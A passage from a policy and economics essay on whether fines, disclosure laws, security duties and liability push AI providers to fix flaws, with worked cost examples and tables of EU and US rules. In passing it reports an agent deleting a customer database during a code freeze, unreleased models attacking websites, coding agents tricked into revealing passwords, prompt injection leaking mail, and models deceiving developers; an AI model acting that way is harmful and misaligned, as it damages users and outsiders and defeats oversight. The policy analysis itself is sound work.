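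Large potential fines did not make X careful beforehand. In 2025, British law already allowed fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports to the European Union never assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. Citing press reports of internal documents, she adds that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

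Suppose X could have prevented the scandal by hiring thirty more people at $500,000 each, or $15 million in total. Press reports put X's revenue at about $2.9 billion in 2025, so the maximum British fine, a tenth of revenue, was about $290 million. The extra staff would have paid for themselves if X had expected at least a 5.2% chance of that fine. Either X thought the chance was lower, or it never made the comparison.

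X's earlier dispute with the Commission may explain why it expected little. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million over matters unrelated to Grok, including blue checkmarks that could mislead users. The Commission accepted X's proposed corrective measures in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking a European court to annul the fine.

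### What became of the fines on chatbots

Italy was the first European country to act against ChatGPT. OpenAI had a data breach on 20 March 2023, and by the end of the month Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered it to stop offering ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about a month later with a privacy notice, a way for people to keep their data out of training, and age checks.

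In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the breach, training its models without a legal basis, and other violations. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*) and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period (Dataconomy, *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT*, 2024).

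In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company's cross-border cases go to the regulator in the country of its main European establishment. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main establishment in February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed the file to the Irish regulator, which can still pursue the allegations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) describes a company's choice of country, and how quickly it gains recognition there, as a strategic lever.

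Days earlier a Luxembourg court had annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. It upheld the finding that Amazon broke the law but sent the case back for the regulator to reconsider whether Amazon was at fault, according to MLex's *Amazon sees Luxembourg appeals court annul €746 million GDPR fine* (2026). The Garante has also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million and ordered it to change how it handles data (EDPB's *AI*).

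The table compares these fines with the American ones. The times run from when the problem became public or, for Amazon and X, from the complaint or investigation that led to the fine.

| Company | Time to penalty | Penalty | Share of a year's worldwide revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 22 months | $575–700 million | 17–21% | Settled |
| Facebook | 16 months | $5 billion | 9% | Settled |
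| Twitter | 31 months | $150 million | 3% | Settled |
| Amazon | 38 months | €746 million | 0.2% | Annulled |
| OpenAI | 20 months | €15 million | 0.4% | Annulled |
| X | 24 months | €120 million | About 5% | In court |

The American penalties survived because the companies agreed to them, usually to end the case. A provider weighing a European fine should discount it for delay and for the chance of winning on appeal. If OpenAI had foreseen in 2023 a €15 million fine with a 50% chance of annulment, its expected fine would have been €7.5 million, before allowing for the chance that no regulator would act.

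The temporary ban changed ChatGPT more than the fine did. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) describes the annulled fine as the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI, but credits the ban with changes that OpenAI would not have made voluntarily. If OpenAI's comparison of its revenue with the fine is right, it earned under €1 million in Italy over the whole period, so losing a month's sales there can't have worried it much. It probably feared that larger countries would follow, since French, Spanish, German and Polish regulators were opening investigations that spring.

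Ireland's Data Protection Commission has worked in a similar way. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year. It also went to court to stop X from training Grok on its users' posts, and X then agreed to stop permanently. Its latest intervention concerns agents. On 4 December it announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could reach, and had now promised not to.

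That promise protects people who write to an agent's user, probably without knowing that an agent reads their mail. Market pressure would do little to protect them. The regulator obtained the promise within weeks, before any training. It did not name the companies, so the public can't check whether they keep it.

### The FTC and the leading AI laboratories

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry became public in September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October the agency sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy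 (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands.

This is fast by the standards of the earlier cases, but a penalty is a long way off. The FTC would still need to show that the companies had misled or unfairly harmed consumers, and many of the incidents involved unreleased models that attacked websites, whose owners weren't customers. Even if it did, a first violation would usually lead to an order without a fine. Penalties under state law may come sooner. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot, and state consumer laws commonly allow fines for a first offence.

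The FTC's investigation can be expensive even without a fine. Anthropic has warned that it could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). It is too early to credit the FTC with any fixes, because OpenAI had tightened the security of its research systems before the subpoenas and was already under pressure from Congress and the White House.

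### What studies of deterrence have measured

Researchers know much more about penalties for pollution and unsafe workplaces than about penalties for weak security. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills in "Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance" (2005). They found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of that drop came from other mills, which now took the regulator more seriously. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

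Matthew Johnson's "Regulation by Shaming" (2020) examined the American workplace safety regulator's press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold involved nearly the same violations, so comparing them shows the effect of publicity. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculated that the regulator would need 210 inspections to achieve the same reduction.

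Both studies have stronger designs than anything available for AI, but their findings may not carry over. A mill measures its discharges every month, so a regulator notices most violations, whereas a firm can have weak security for years before an attacker finds it. There are also thousands of comparable workplaces but only a handful of leading AI providers. The spillover might still be large among so few firms, because each watches the others closely.

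The closest evidence on security comes from American health care. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, in "Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector" (2014), found that organisations that invested before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested after one. The benefit was smaller when regulators had required the spending. One explanation is that firms required to invest buy what satisfies an assessor. But organisations that invest voluntarily may also be better run, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

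Breaches are rare, which makes it difficult to measure directly whether enforcement reduces them. If researchers compared 80 companies under FTC orders with 80 similar companies without them, and 5% of the companies without orders had a breach each year, they would expect 20 breaches in that group over five years. If an order halved the risk, they would expect 10 in the other group. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if orders had no effect. Better monitoring under an order would also reveal breaches that the company would otherwise have missed, so an order that reduced breaches could appear to fail.

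### Whether dominance makes a firm a likelier target

Small firms can be harder to penalise than large ones. By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 online services, but had collected only £135,000, under 2%, from two of them. Griffiths (2026) explains in a letter to a parliamentary committee that most of the early cases concerned small overseas services with no British assets to seize. Ofcom expects larger companies to pay more readily. Some small firms do comply, such as a pornography provider that introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026).

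Fines that rise with revenue also work better on a dominant provider. Suppose each customer pays $300 a year and a regulator fines 5% of annual revenue. A provider with a million customers stands to lose $6 million from a flaw, $4 million less than the fix costs. Its fine would be $15 million, so a 27% chance of being fined would make up the difference. A provider with ten million customers, so locked in that only 0.1% would leave, also stands to lose $6 million, and it faces the same $4 million gap if its size doesn't raise the cost of the fix. Its fine would be $150 million, so a 2.7% chance is enough.

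Size also helps firms resist penalties, since a large firm can afford to fight for years and may have a government's support. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case against its European fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The European Commission said it would defend the decision in court, but other European regulators now have to consider the risk of a dispute with Washington before penalising an American provider.

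Governments that depend on a product have a reason to go easy on its supplier. Weeks after Equifax disclosed its data breach, the US tax authority gave it a $7.25 million contract without competitive bidding, then suspended the contract. ProPublica reported in 2024 that after the SolarWinds attack, Microsoft answered a White House request for help by giving agencies free security upgrades and consultants to install them. When the free period ended, many agencies began paying for the upgrades because switching was expensive. A security failure had left the government more dependent on Microsoft, which would make any threat to stop buying from it less credible.

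Dominance has not shielded the leading AI laboratories from government scrutiny so far. The FTC sent its first demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic has told prospective investors that it expects to keep receiving disproportionate scrutiny. The companies' prominence, the seriousness of the incidents and their relations with the administration could each explain that attention. American agencies use these companies' models, though they can replace a model more easily than an operating system. If agencies come to rely on agents that hold years of their records and working knowledge, an official who wants to penalise a provider may first have to consider whether the government can manage without it.

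## What mandatory disclosure can achieve

Regulators can't penalise a failure they don't know about, and customers can't leave because of it. Anthropic, Google and GitHub published no advisory after Aonan Guan got their coding agents to reveal passwords, and under the decision rule, staying quiet made financial sense. Mandatory disclosure removes that option. Its effect depends on who receives the information. Some laws require a notice to the people affected, and others require a confidential report to an agency.

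### How disclosure can lead to a fix

Disclosure can work through customers. The base example assumed that all of them know about the flaw. Suppose instead that only a quarter of them learn of it, and 4% of those leave:

0.25 × 0.04 × 1,000,000 × $600 = $6 million

Without a disclosure law, the provider leaves the flaw in place because the fix costs $10 million. If a law makes the provider tell every customer, it stands to lose $24 million if it doesn't fix the flaw, so it does. The fix pays for itself once about 42% of customers know, so the notice doesn't have to reach everyone.

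| Customers who learn of the flaw | Loss if 4% of them leave | Loss if 1% of them leave |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| 42% | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| 100% | $24 million | $6 million |

If only 1% of informed customers can leave, even full disclosure costs the provider just $6 million, and the provider does not fix the flaw. Disclosure alone therefore fails where lock-in is strong, as it probably is for agents inside office suites. Disclosure should work better for companies that rent models through a gateway and can move their work within days.

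For disclosure to encourage fixes, customers also have to distinguish repaired flaws from open ones. Suppose 3% would leave on hearing of a flaw that the provider had fixed, and 4% if it were still open. Disclosure then costs the provider $18 million if it has fixed the flaw and $24 million if it hasn't, so the fix saves only $6 million and isn't worth making. In that case, a disclosure law gives the provider a strong reason to prevent flaws, but also a strong reason to hide any that occur. It is mildly reassuring that Telang and Wattal found software vendors lost less value when they had a patch ready.

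Disclosure can also work through a deadline. A researcher or public body tells the vendor about a flaw and sets a date for publishing the details. After that date attackers can use them, so a vendor without a patch faces attacks and the refunds, support costs and lawsuits that follow. These costs can put some pressure on a vendor even when its customers can't leave.

### Whether informed customers leave

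*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested the first mechanism on Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that hackers had been stealing card details from the chain's tills, apparently for months without Home Depot noticing. The company later put the number of cards at 56 million.

The breach affected the whole chain, so the researchers had no unaffected stores for comparison. Instead, they compared stores near a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with stores farther away. Of the 302 stores in their data, 188 had a Lowe's within three miles, and customers of the other 114 had no convenient alternative. If customers punish a careless firm when they can, sales should have fallen further at the stores near a Lowe's.

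Debit card records from one large bank, covering 20 weeks around the news, showed no such difference. Home Depot seems to have expected this. In its press release that month, the company warned investors about the costs of litigation and repairs but didn't mention lost customers.

Hydari and colleagues suggest that disclosure laws may therefore be ineffective, but their data support only the narrower conclusion that customers didn't leave in large numbers. The estimate for store visits has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and the margin for sales is about three times as wide. The study could therefore have missed a 4% loss of customers, which would be enough to make the fix worth paying for in the base example. The comparison would also miss shoppers who cut back equally at both groups of stores. Card theft also gives customers less reason to leave than a leaked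 mailbox would, because banks usually refund fraudulent charges and a leak can't be undone.

### Breach laws and identity theft

Between 2003 and 2018 all 50 American states passed laws requiring organisations to tell people when a breach exposes their personal information. The states acted at different times, so researchers can compare those that had a law with those that didn't yet.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated the effect of state disclosure laws using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. After controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends, they found that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose origin was known, so the laws probably reduced identity theft as a whole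 by no more than about 2%.

Firms may have improved their security, or people may have protected themselves after a notice, for instance by freezing their credit. Romanosky and colleagues expected both effects, and a count of thefts can't separate them. People's precautions reduce the harm from a flaw but don't give the provider any more reason to fix it. These precautions could still matter a good deal for outsiders such as the executives in Lemkin's database, who had no other way to protect themselves.

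Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, studied the provisions of these laws separately. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it, chosen to match the adopting state's earlier record. Requiring firms to notify a state regulator and extending the law to encrypted data each cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. The basic duty to notify the people affected and letting victims sue each cut them by only 3% to 5%. Kesari concludes that market pressure alone is unlikely to deter breaches and that regulators play an important part.

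He also found that reports rose by about 5% in states that made firms send notices even when they judged the risk to be low. Legal scholars had warned that people who receive too many notices stop reading them. Notices may also prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have missed, in which case part of the increase doesn't reflect more theft. Either way, the finding is a reason for caution about requiring notices for AI agents, which often make small mistakes. If every wrong answer produced a notice, customers would probably ignore the serious ones, such as a notice about their mailbox.

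Researchers disagree about whether laws that require firms to report breaches also reduce them. Some have found significantly fewer incidents at firms that came under the laws, and that these firms also appointed more executives who specialise in IT. Others have found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Changes in the number of breaches are hard to measure because the laws also make more breaches visible.

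### Firms that keep quiet

Compulsory disclosure can lead managers to hide more bad news. *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, by Ostertág and Stanek, reports that Cao, Phan and Silveri studied 3,615 listed American firms from 1997 to 2019 and found that breach-notification laws raised the risk of a share-price crash. A crash is a sudden, unusually large fall, which happens when bad news that managers have withheld comes out all at once.

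Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024) found the same pattern. They suggest that managers hold back other bad news so that investors won't overreact when the law forces them to announce a breach. The effect is larger where managers have more incentive or ability to hide bad news. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, argue that the laws lower the risk to shareholders because managers respond by reducing their firms' exposure to cyberattacks. Some firms may invest in security while others hide bad news. Crash risk is also only indirect evidence of concealment, because it doesn't show what managers were hiding.

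Attacks that firms concealed and outsiders later uncovered are more direct evidence. In the years when disclosure to investors was largely voluntary, firms lost about 3.6% of their value in the month when outsiders exposed an attack, and 0.7% when they announced one themselves. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a firm loses less on average by concealing an attack if the chance of exposure is below about 19%. The true threshold may be higher, because firms hid the more serious attacks, which would have cost them more than 0.7% to announce.

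Small penalties won't change that calculation. Around 2009, the maximum civil penalties for failing to notify people ranged from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida, according to a list by Romanosky and colleagues. A provider that hosts its own agent is also well placed to conceal a failure, because only the provider has the full logs. A disclosure law therefore depends on researchers, journalists and employees to reveal what the provider leaves out.

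### Deadlines and patches

The evidence that publication makes vendors patch faster is stronger than the evidence that customers leave. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* used records from CERT, a public coordination centre for software flaws, and the website SecurityFocus to estimate that publication raises the chance of a patch nearly two-and-a-half-fold. If a vendor would otherwise have a 1% chance of patching a flaw each day, half of all flaws would still be open after 69 days. Raising that chance to 2.5% would shorten the time to 27 days.

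Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT hadn't disclosed, so the publisher's reputation may matter. The results held up in a second public dataset. But they are about software from the early 2000s, when few vendors had a formal process for handling reports, so the effect may be smaller for a large AI company with a security team.

A rougher analysis illustrates how hard the effect is to measure. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) used the same researchers' data on 2001 to 2003. Before adjusting for severity, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than flaws that only they knew about, probably because people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After the adjustment, the blog concluded that private reporting lengthens the wait by 35%, or 63% in a later version. But its model gives private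 reporting a positive coefficient, which in a model of this type normally means a faster patch. The blog may therefore have the direction of the effect wrong, so it adds little to the published study.

### How long to wait before publishing

Publishing a flaw can push the vendor to fix it, but it also tells attackers how to use it. Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this trade-off in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a public body chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor, knowing the date, decides when to release its patch. Vendors bear only part of their customers' losses, so they generally release patches later than is best for society. The best policy is to shorten the secret period enough that the vendor releases its patch sooner, but not so much that customers go undefended for long.

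Suppose a patch costs $360 million divided by the number of days the engineers have, so a 120-day patch costs $3 million and a 40-day patch costs $9 million. While the flaw is secret, a few attackers find it and do $100,000 of harm a day. After publication, the harm rises to $900,000 a day until the patch comes out. The provider bears a quarter of the harm and picks the release date that costs it least.

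| Publication date | Patch released | Cost of patch | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 120 | $3 million | $12 million | $15 million |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $4 million | $9 million | $13 million |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $6 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Immediately | Day 40 | $9 million | $36 million | $45 million |

A 60-day deadline gives the lowest total, and immediate publication is by far the worst choice, even though it produces the quickest patch.

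Lock-in changes the best deadline. Suppose lock-in leaves the provider bearing only 5% of the harm. With no deadline, it would wait 268 days to release the patch, and the total cost would be $28 million. A 60-day deadline would raise the total to about $37 million, because the provider would miss it and release the patch on day 89, after a month of open attacks. With a 90-day deadline, the provider would deliver on time, and the total would be $13 million. Publishers who set the same deadline for every provider may therefore do harm when a provider bears little of the harm itself.

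The objection about attackers is weaker for agents that a provider hosts itself. Because no customer is left with an unpatched copy, publishing the details after the fix exposes almost nobody.

The objection is stronger for prompt injection, because providers can't fully remove the weakness and a published attack may keep working in some form. Publication still lets customers protect themselves, for example by disconnecting the agent from their mail. Light users can do that easily, but a company that has built its work around the agent may have to accept the risk.

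### The rules in December 2026

Europe and the United States now have several laws that could require an AI provider to report a failure. They differ most in whether anyone outside government sees the report.

| Rule | What firms must report | To whom | How fast | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Not usually, but the firm must tell affected users |
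| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market regulator | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general models, since August 2025 | The same kinds of incident | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No |
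| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | The state | 72 hours | Only general yearly reports |
| SEC rule, since December 2023 | Cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors | Investors, through a filing | Four business days after the firm judges the incident material | Yes |

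The Cyber Resilience Act is the fastest and comes closest to the problem of unfixed flaws. Providers must report a flaw once they have reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used it, so the duty would miss flaws that friendly researchers find first, such as the forged click in Claude for Chrome and the weaknesses Guan found. The Act covers software that customers install and the online services that software needs to work, but generally not agents that people use only through a website. Providers would have to report an agent's own blunder only if regulators treated it as a severe security incident. The Act's wider product security duties don't apply until December 2027.

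The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems was due to start on 2 August 2026. During 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules start, the reporting duty has little to apply to. Even afterwards it won't cover most agents, because general coding, email and browser agents aren't on the high-risk list.

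The separate duty for the most capable general models is already in force, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking it. Sexualised images of real people, like those Grok made, could count as a breach of fundamental rights. Losing 100 hours of work almost certainly wouldn't count as serious harm to property.

California's law has a much higher threshold. A critical safety incident involves death or injury from a stolen, altered or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The $40 million of harm in the base example is 4% of that amount. The law also applies only to developers of the largest models, so Replit would not have had to report anything even if its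 agent had wiped every customer's data. New York's law closely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline.

Confidential reporting gives providers less reason to hide failures, because they lose no customers by reporting them. Kesari's results suggest that regulators can make good use of reports. But confidential reports don't help a buyer choose between two agents, so they don't solve the used-car problem that Anderson described.

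The SEC's rule is the only one in the table that routinely makes a named company's incident public. Ostertág and Stanek found just 48 filings by the end of June 2025, including updates to earlier ones. Share prices fell by an average of 3.1% in the five days after a filing, although four filings by industrial companies account for more than half of that average.

The rule would reveal few agent failures, because it covers only listed companies and defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that puts information or systems at risk. A prompt injection that leaked mail would probably qualify, but Replit had given its agent access to the database it deleted, so that failure looks more like a malfunction. False statements by a model don't qualify, though Song and colleagues found that accuracy failures cost companies the most. The incident must also matter to a reasonable investor. A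 failure that cost a $3 trillion company $1 billion would change its value by 0.03%, and the company could reasonably decide that it had nothing to file.

Older data-protection laws cover more of the everyday failures. Most American breach laws apply when someone acquires personal information without permission, so they would cover a leak but not a deletion. The EU's GDPR also covers accidental loss and destruction of personal data. Under it, a firm must tell the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must tell those affected if the risk is high.

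Under the GDPR, however, the duty to tell the regulator falls on the business that decides how to use the data. In a case like the Replit deletion, that would be Lemkin's company, and Replit would only have to inform that company. If one flawed agent caused small breaches at a thousand deployers, regulators in many countries would receive a thousand reports, possibly none of which would mention the provider. Requiring each report to name the agent and the model behind it would let regulators see the pattern and raise it with the one firm that could fix the flaw.

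## Security duties, liability and easier switching compared

Disclosure gets a flaw fixed only if enough customers hear about it and can leave. Where customers can't leave, or where the victims aren't customers, governments can require the fix, make the provider pay for the harm, or make leaving easier.

### Security duties

A security duty requires a provider to fix certain flaws even if few customers would leave over them. The broadest example is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), whose main duties start on 11 December 2027. Software makers will have to design their products securely and keep fixing vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the products, which generally means at least five years. A maker that knows its product doesn't meet these requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it. Security updates must normally be free, even for locked-in customers.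 Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The threat of having to withdraw the product from Europe may matter more than the fine. In the base example with 1% of customers leaving, the provider saves $4 million by ignoring the flaw. If 300,000 of its million customers are in Europe, losing them all would cost it $180 million. The provider would fix the flaw if it saw more than a 2.2% chance of having to withdraw.

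The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), makers must judge risks against a legal threshold and can't excuse a weakness by pointing to their costs or commercial strategy. If no available measure reduces a risk enough, the maker may have to change what the product does. For prompt injection, which nobody can fully prevent, this could matter more than any duty to patch. A provider might have to remove a mode like "Act without asking", or make the agent seek approval before it sends data anywhere. However, the guidance isn't legally binding, and the Act doesn't define exactly how much risk is acceptable. A regulator that sets too strict a threshold could force providers to spend more on a fix than the harm it prevents would cost.

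The Act also covers AI agents unevenly. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance includes browser extensions and installed apps but generally leaves out software used only through a browser. Claude for Chrome is therefore probably covered. The Act could cover an assistant's phone app and the servers the app depends on, but not the same assistant on its website. A separate EU directive requires larger cloud companies to manage their security risks, but it regulates the company more than the product.

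The Act might also cover some of an agent's own mistakes. Its technical requirements include protecting data against changes that the user has not authorised, which fits an agent deleting data during a code freeze quite well. But the Act is about cybersecurity, and regulators may decide that it doesn't cover mistakes that involve no attacker.

There is little evidence on how such duties work, since these haven't started. One known weakness is that a maker can publish a fix that nobody installs. *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2023) covers the web servers of more than 150,000 American organisations from 2000 to 2018. About 76% of those with a severe flaw had not installed the free update six months after its release. Organisations that used cloud hosting updated faster. A provider that runs its agent on its own servers avoids most of this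 problem, so a duty to patch should achieve more there than for ordinary software. Unfortunately, the Act generally leaves out agents that people use only through a website.

Duties also burden small firms more. If the paperwork and testing cost each provider $2 million, that is $2 per customer for a provider with a million customers and $100 per customer for one with 20,000, a sixth of the $600 each customer is worth. A duty meant to discipline a dominant provider could therefore protect it from competitors.

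### When a minimum standard backfires

A weak standard can make AI products less safe than no standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that builds a general model and a deployer that adapts it. The two agree on how to share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The provider then does its safety work, and the deployer adds to it.

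Suppose each point of safety brings in $100, which the provider and the deployer split equally, and adding s points costs a firm s²/2 dollars. Each firm adds points until the next one would cost more than its $50 share of the revenue, so each adds 50 points.

| Standard | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
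| Deployer must reach 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Deployer must reach 120 | 10 | 110 | 120 | About $5,950 | About zero |
| Provider must reach 100, deployer 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

When the deployer must meet a standard of 80, the provider can stop working on safety, because the deployer has to make up the difference or leave the market. The provider earns more and the product gets worse. In this example, any standard for the deployer between 75 and 100 has that effect. If the provider takes three-quarters of the revenue instead of half, the range starts at about 63, so weak standards are more likely to backfire when the provider has more bargaining power.

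Holding both firms to a standard can leave both better off, as in the last row. Without a rule, each firm ignores the half of the benefit that goes to the other, and neither can trust the other to do more. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds that a standard for deployers does not backfire. In the earlier example, the provider buys 625 training examples, which are equivalent to 25 for each of the 100 deployers, and each deployer buys another 75 to reach its target of 100. A standard of 80 changes nothing because the deployers already exceed it. A standard of 140 makes each deployer buy 115 instead of 75, and the provider still buys 625.

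If regulators instead require the provider to buy 2,500 examples, each deployer buys fewer, so the industry saves money but the chatbots are exactly as safe as before. To make the chatbots safer, the rule would have to require more than 10,000 examples, 16 times what the provider now buys. Tsoy warns that too strict a rule could drive the provider out of the market.

The two models differ mainly in how deployers respond when the provider cuts back. In Tsoy's model, deployers top up to a fixed total, so they replace whatever the provider leaves out even without a rule. In the other model, the deployer adds 50 points regardless of what the provider does, so cutting back leaves the provider with a less valuable product unless a standard forces the deployer to fill the gap.

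The timing of the bargaining matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on their shares before the provider does any safety work, so the provider keeps its half even if it does none. In Tsoy's model, they bargain afterwards, and a deployer facing a lot of extra training pays a lower fee. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues prove their result for costs that rise with the square of the safety added, and expect it to hold for higher powers, whereas Tsoy's training costs rise linearly.

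The right economic model probably depends on the flaw. Replit could split its databases without help from the company that supplied its AI model, so a deployer can fully make up for the provider on that kind of flaw, as in Tsoy's model. Few deployers can make someone else's AI model better at ignoring hidden instructions, and their costs would climb steeply if they tried, so backfiring is a more realistic danger for prompt injection.

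This is a concern for the Cyber Resilience Act, which puts its duties on whoever sells the finished product. If a small company sells an app that uses another firm's model over the internet, the Act generally doesn't cover the model, because the small company didn't design it. The small company alone then has to meet the standard. The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap by requiring providers of the most capable general models to assess serious risks and protect the models against attack, but those duties mostly concern large-scale dangers. Neither law requires a model to resist prompt injection to any particular degree.

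### Liability

Liability makes the provider pay for harm after it happens. If L is the compensation the provider expects to pay unless it makes the fix, it gains from fixing when

d × N × V + F + L > C

In the base example with 1% of customers leaving, the provider will pay for the $10 million fix once it expects more than $4 million in claims, a tenth of the harm. It will pay for a $30 million fix only if it expects victims to recover more than 60% of the harm. The regulator doesn't need to know what any fix costs, because the provider can compare the cost with the claims it expects. Liability can also cover the $15 million of harm to outsiders, which market pressure mostly doesn't reflect.

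Europe is about to extend liability to software. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). It covers AI systems and software sold as an online service, but not non-commercial open-source software, according to the IAPP (2024), a privacy professionals' association. The directive therefore covers the website-based agents that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out.

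Several of the directive's rules help people who would otherwise struggle to sue an AI company. Courts can order the company to hand over evidence and explain it clearly, and can presume that a product was defective when its technical complexity makes this too hard to prove. The company can't exclude its liability by contract. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that a company can be liable for a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. The directive also drops the old €500 threshold for property claims, which matters for agents because much of the harm they do is small.

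But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. A summary by the European Parliament lists death, personal injury, property damage, and loss of data not used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand won't have to compensate customers under these rules for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves such losses with the customer.

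| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No |
| Spends a user's money on the wrong thing | No |
| Leaks a user's private mail | Not for the loss of privacy itself, though data protection law may allow a claim |
| Makes a sexualised image of a stranger | Only if the victim suffers a recognised psychological injury or other covered damage |

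Most of the failures described so far fall outside the directive. Lemkin's records were business data, and so was the law professor's syllabus. As a company, the AI startup Hugging Face couldn't use the directive against OpenAI either.

The directive also depends on national laws, and most countries are late in passing them. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs, Reed Smith reports. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Until a country passes its law, victims there generally can't use the new rules against a private company.

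In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier to sue AI companies for carelessness, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The AI Act allows fines but gives victims no right to compensation, so it doesn't replace liability.

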